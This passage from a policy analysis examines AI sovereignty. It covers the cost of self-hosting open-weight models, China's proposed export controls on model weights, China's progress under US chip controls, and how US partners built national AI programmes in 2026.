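Open models are cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a partner that pays a Chinese company for access still depends on a foreign service, and has to run the model on its own chips to be independent.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. The cost of a large cluster implies a price of $30,000–50,000 per chip, so a 64-chip installation would cost $2–3 million. It would draw about 100 kilowatts. Fifty installations would cost about $100–160 million, which fits the paper's estimate for a national system. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip and would also need engineers.

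The best chips for this are American, and exporting them to a few destinations still requires a licence. Once the chips are installed, Washington has much less control over them than over a hosted model. A partner that buys early therefore has a fairly secure fallback, though it will become less useful as newer models need more memory.

### China could restrict its models too

A partner that relies on Chinese models depends on China to keep publishing new ones. By July 2026 the Chinese government was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Days later, President Xi Jinping called for more open source in a speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into that call,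 because Xi called for security and control in the same speech.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model's weights would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
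- it ranks among the world's top ten on one of several measures.

No released Chinese model met the first condition, and only four met the second. The third is vague enough to cover many more, since ranking bodies often disagree.

*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps without a licence. That is the less secure kind of access for a partner. The draft would also exempt models that are already public. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, adds that officials have proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. If the final rule includes these, most releases could continue, but the government would have a record of each one and a way to stop later ones.

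Companies have had to register such exports since October, and DeepSeek and MiniMax soon did. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), the rest was still a proposal in early December, but companies have already begun to adapt. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' hacking abilities. China may thus be moving towards tiered access of its own, with open weights as the lower tier.

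The United States could also restrict Chinese open-weight models. In July, after reports that Washington was considering such limits, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open models in general. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. Woodward and Rogoyski advise partners to keep their own copies of the weights, because either government could close the website that distributes them.

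### What China achieved with fewer chips

China is the best evidence of how a state fares without the most advanced chips, although it has far more engineers and money than any partner of the United States. American chip controls have applied to it since October 2022. Four years later, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk, which describes China as still short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training the American model Grok 4 in 2025 took 25 times as many operations.

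According to the formula above, China would be about 17 months behind with a twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power. The measured lag is only four to seven months. Part of the difference is probably due to tests that overstate the abilities of Chinese models. The rest suggests that Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip, or that matching the leader's models is easier than developing them first.

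Both explanations have some support. Many Chinese laboratories use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a very large model is active for each piece of text. A follower can also train its model on answers from a stronger one, a method called distillation. This saves research but requires someone else to have built the stronger model.

The effect of evasion is harder to assess. Smuggling and renting abroad gave Chinese companies more chips, but their known training runs did not need many. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours for 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, the largest Chinese runs would take about 17 million chip-hours, or 7,800 chips for three months. China had legally bought many times that number before each round of controls took effect. Smuggled and rented chips probably mattered more for running experiments, serving customers, and increasing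 the number of laboratories that could compete at once.

China's own chips have contributed less. In 2025 Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C, had a TPP of about 12,000, three-quarters of the H100's, and the company could make relatively few AI chips. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found parts from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of the 910C. Some apparently domestic production therefore relied on stockpiling foreign parts or evading export controls, which makes it hard to tell how much China's own chipmaking has contributed.

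The controls do not seem to have stopped China from producing good models, but they have probably kept its training runs small and left it with less computing power to serve customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that publishing weights served China well under these controls because it encouraged innovation at home and let Chinese models spread abroad. Publishing weights also lets users run the models on their own chips instead of China's.

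### What partners chose in 2026

By 2026 most large economies had a national AI programme, but few were trying to match the American frontier. In the Center for a New American Security's index of these programmes, about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

| Partner | Main effort | Continuing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Plan to raise €200 billion, partly for gigafactories | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
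| UAE | Falcon open-weight models, about $148 billion reportedly invested since 2024 | American chips, limits on cooperation with China |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, with over $100 billion planned | American chips and rules |
| India | Sarvam's models for Indian languages | Foreign chips and capital |
| Japan | Domestic models as a fallback | Some built on Chinese models |
| South Korea | Contest to build a national model from scratch | American chips |
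| Canada | C$2 billion for computing, support for Cohere | American chips |

Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, about half a percent as many chips as Colossus 2 has. A company of that size can offer European governments a supplier subject to European law, but it is unlikely to offer them the most capable model.

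Countries differ over how much of a national AI model must be developed domestically. In March, Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the Japanese government, as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea has been stricter. In January 2026, it dropped the internet company Naver from its national contest after finding that Naver's model used a component from Qwen.

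Japan's approach is much cheaper, and it is enough for a government that mainly wants a model that works well in Japanese and control over its data. South Korea's approach gives its engineers practice in training a model from scratch, which they would need if China stopped publishing weights. That risk is pressing for India, where many businesses use DeepSeek or Qwen. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the draft rules leave these businesses unsure about future releases.

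Several partners could pool their money. The EU's gigafactories are one attempt, and the UAE is financing a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a larger project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, beginning with a pilot. Allies would join largely to get advanced chips. They would gain a share in frontier AI but not independence, since the United States would lead the project and control the chips, its most important input. The United States would also have to agree to share what it now withholds. A pooled project without the United States would avoid that problem but might stall like the Galileo satellite navigation project, whose members spent years arguing over contracts. A five-year delay is tolerable for a navigation satellite, but an AI model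 is outdated within months.

The cheapest choice is to keep using American models while preparing a substitute. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends having at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model at home that operators regularly practise switching to. The American government has a similar policy for itself. The president's memorandum of 5 June 2026 told security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers, including open-source ones.

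### Whether withholding speeds these efforts up

Supporters of sharing argue that each refusal gives partners another reason to build their own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where even US allies built alternatives because the United States might deny them GPS. They expect repeated coercion over AI to have the same effect, and they worry more about AI because private companies control it.

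The UAE released Falcon in 2023, India and Canada funded their programmes in 2024, and the EU and South Korea began theirs in 2025, so the directive of June 2026 did not prompt these efforts. As with the older weapons programmes, the refusal probably influenced what partners build more than whether they build. It gives them a strong reason to spend on computers that can run a model in their own countries, but a weaker reason to spend billions on training one.

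The opposing argument is that the gap is too wide for partners to close, however angry they are. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's computing power for frontier AI. Laboratories need computing for experiments and failed attempts as well as for the final training run, and they need experienced people to learn from them. By one calculation, Britain's Isambard-AI, which has about 5,400 chips roughly equal to H100s, could complete a training run the size of China's largest in a little over four months if it did nothing else. But Britain would then have one model, already several months old when finished, and would have to start again on a larger machine.

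A refused partner is therefore more likely to adopt a Chinese model than to train a frontier model of its own. In the cost-benefit formula for withholding, q was the chance that refusal produces a rival product. In AI, the rival product already exists and is free to download, so refusal mainly increases its use. This may hurt the United States more than if the partner built its own model, because China benefits.

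Open models also limit what withholding can achieve. As long as they trail by four to seven months, the United States cannot deny a partner any particular ability for much longer than that, though it can keep a head start by renewing it with each release. AISI regards such an interval as time for defenders with access to the best models to prepare before attackers have the same abilities. A few months may be enough to repair widely used software, but not to replace a hospital's old computers. If China stops publishing its best weights, the interval will grow, and partners without a frontier laboratory will have to wait longer for new abilities.
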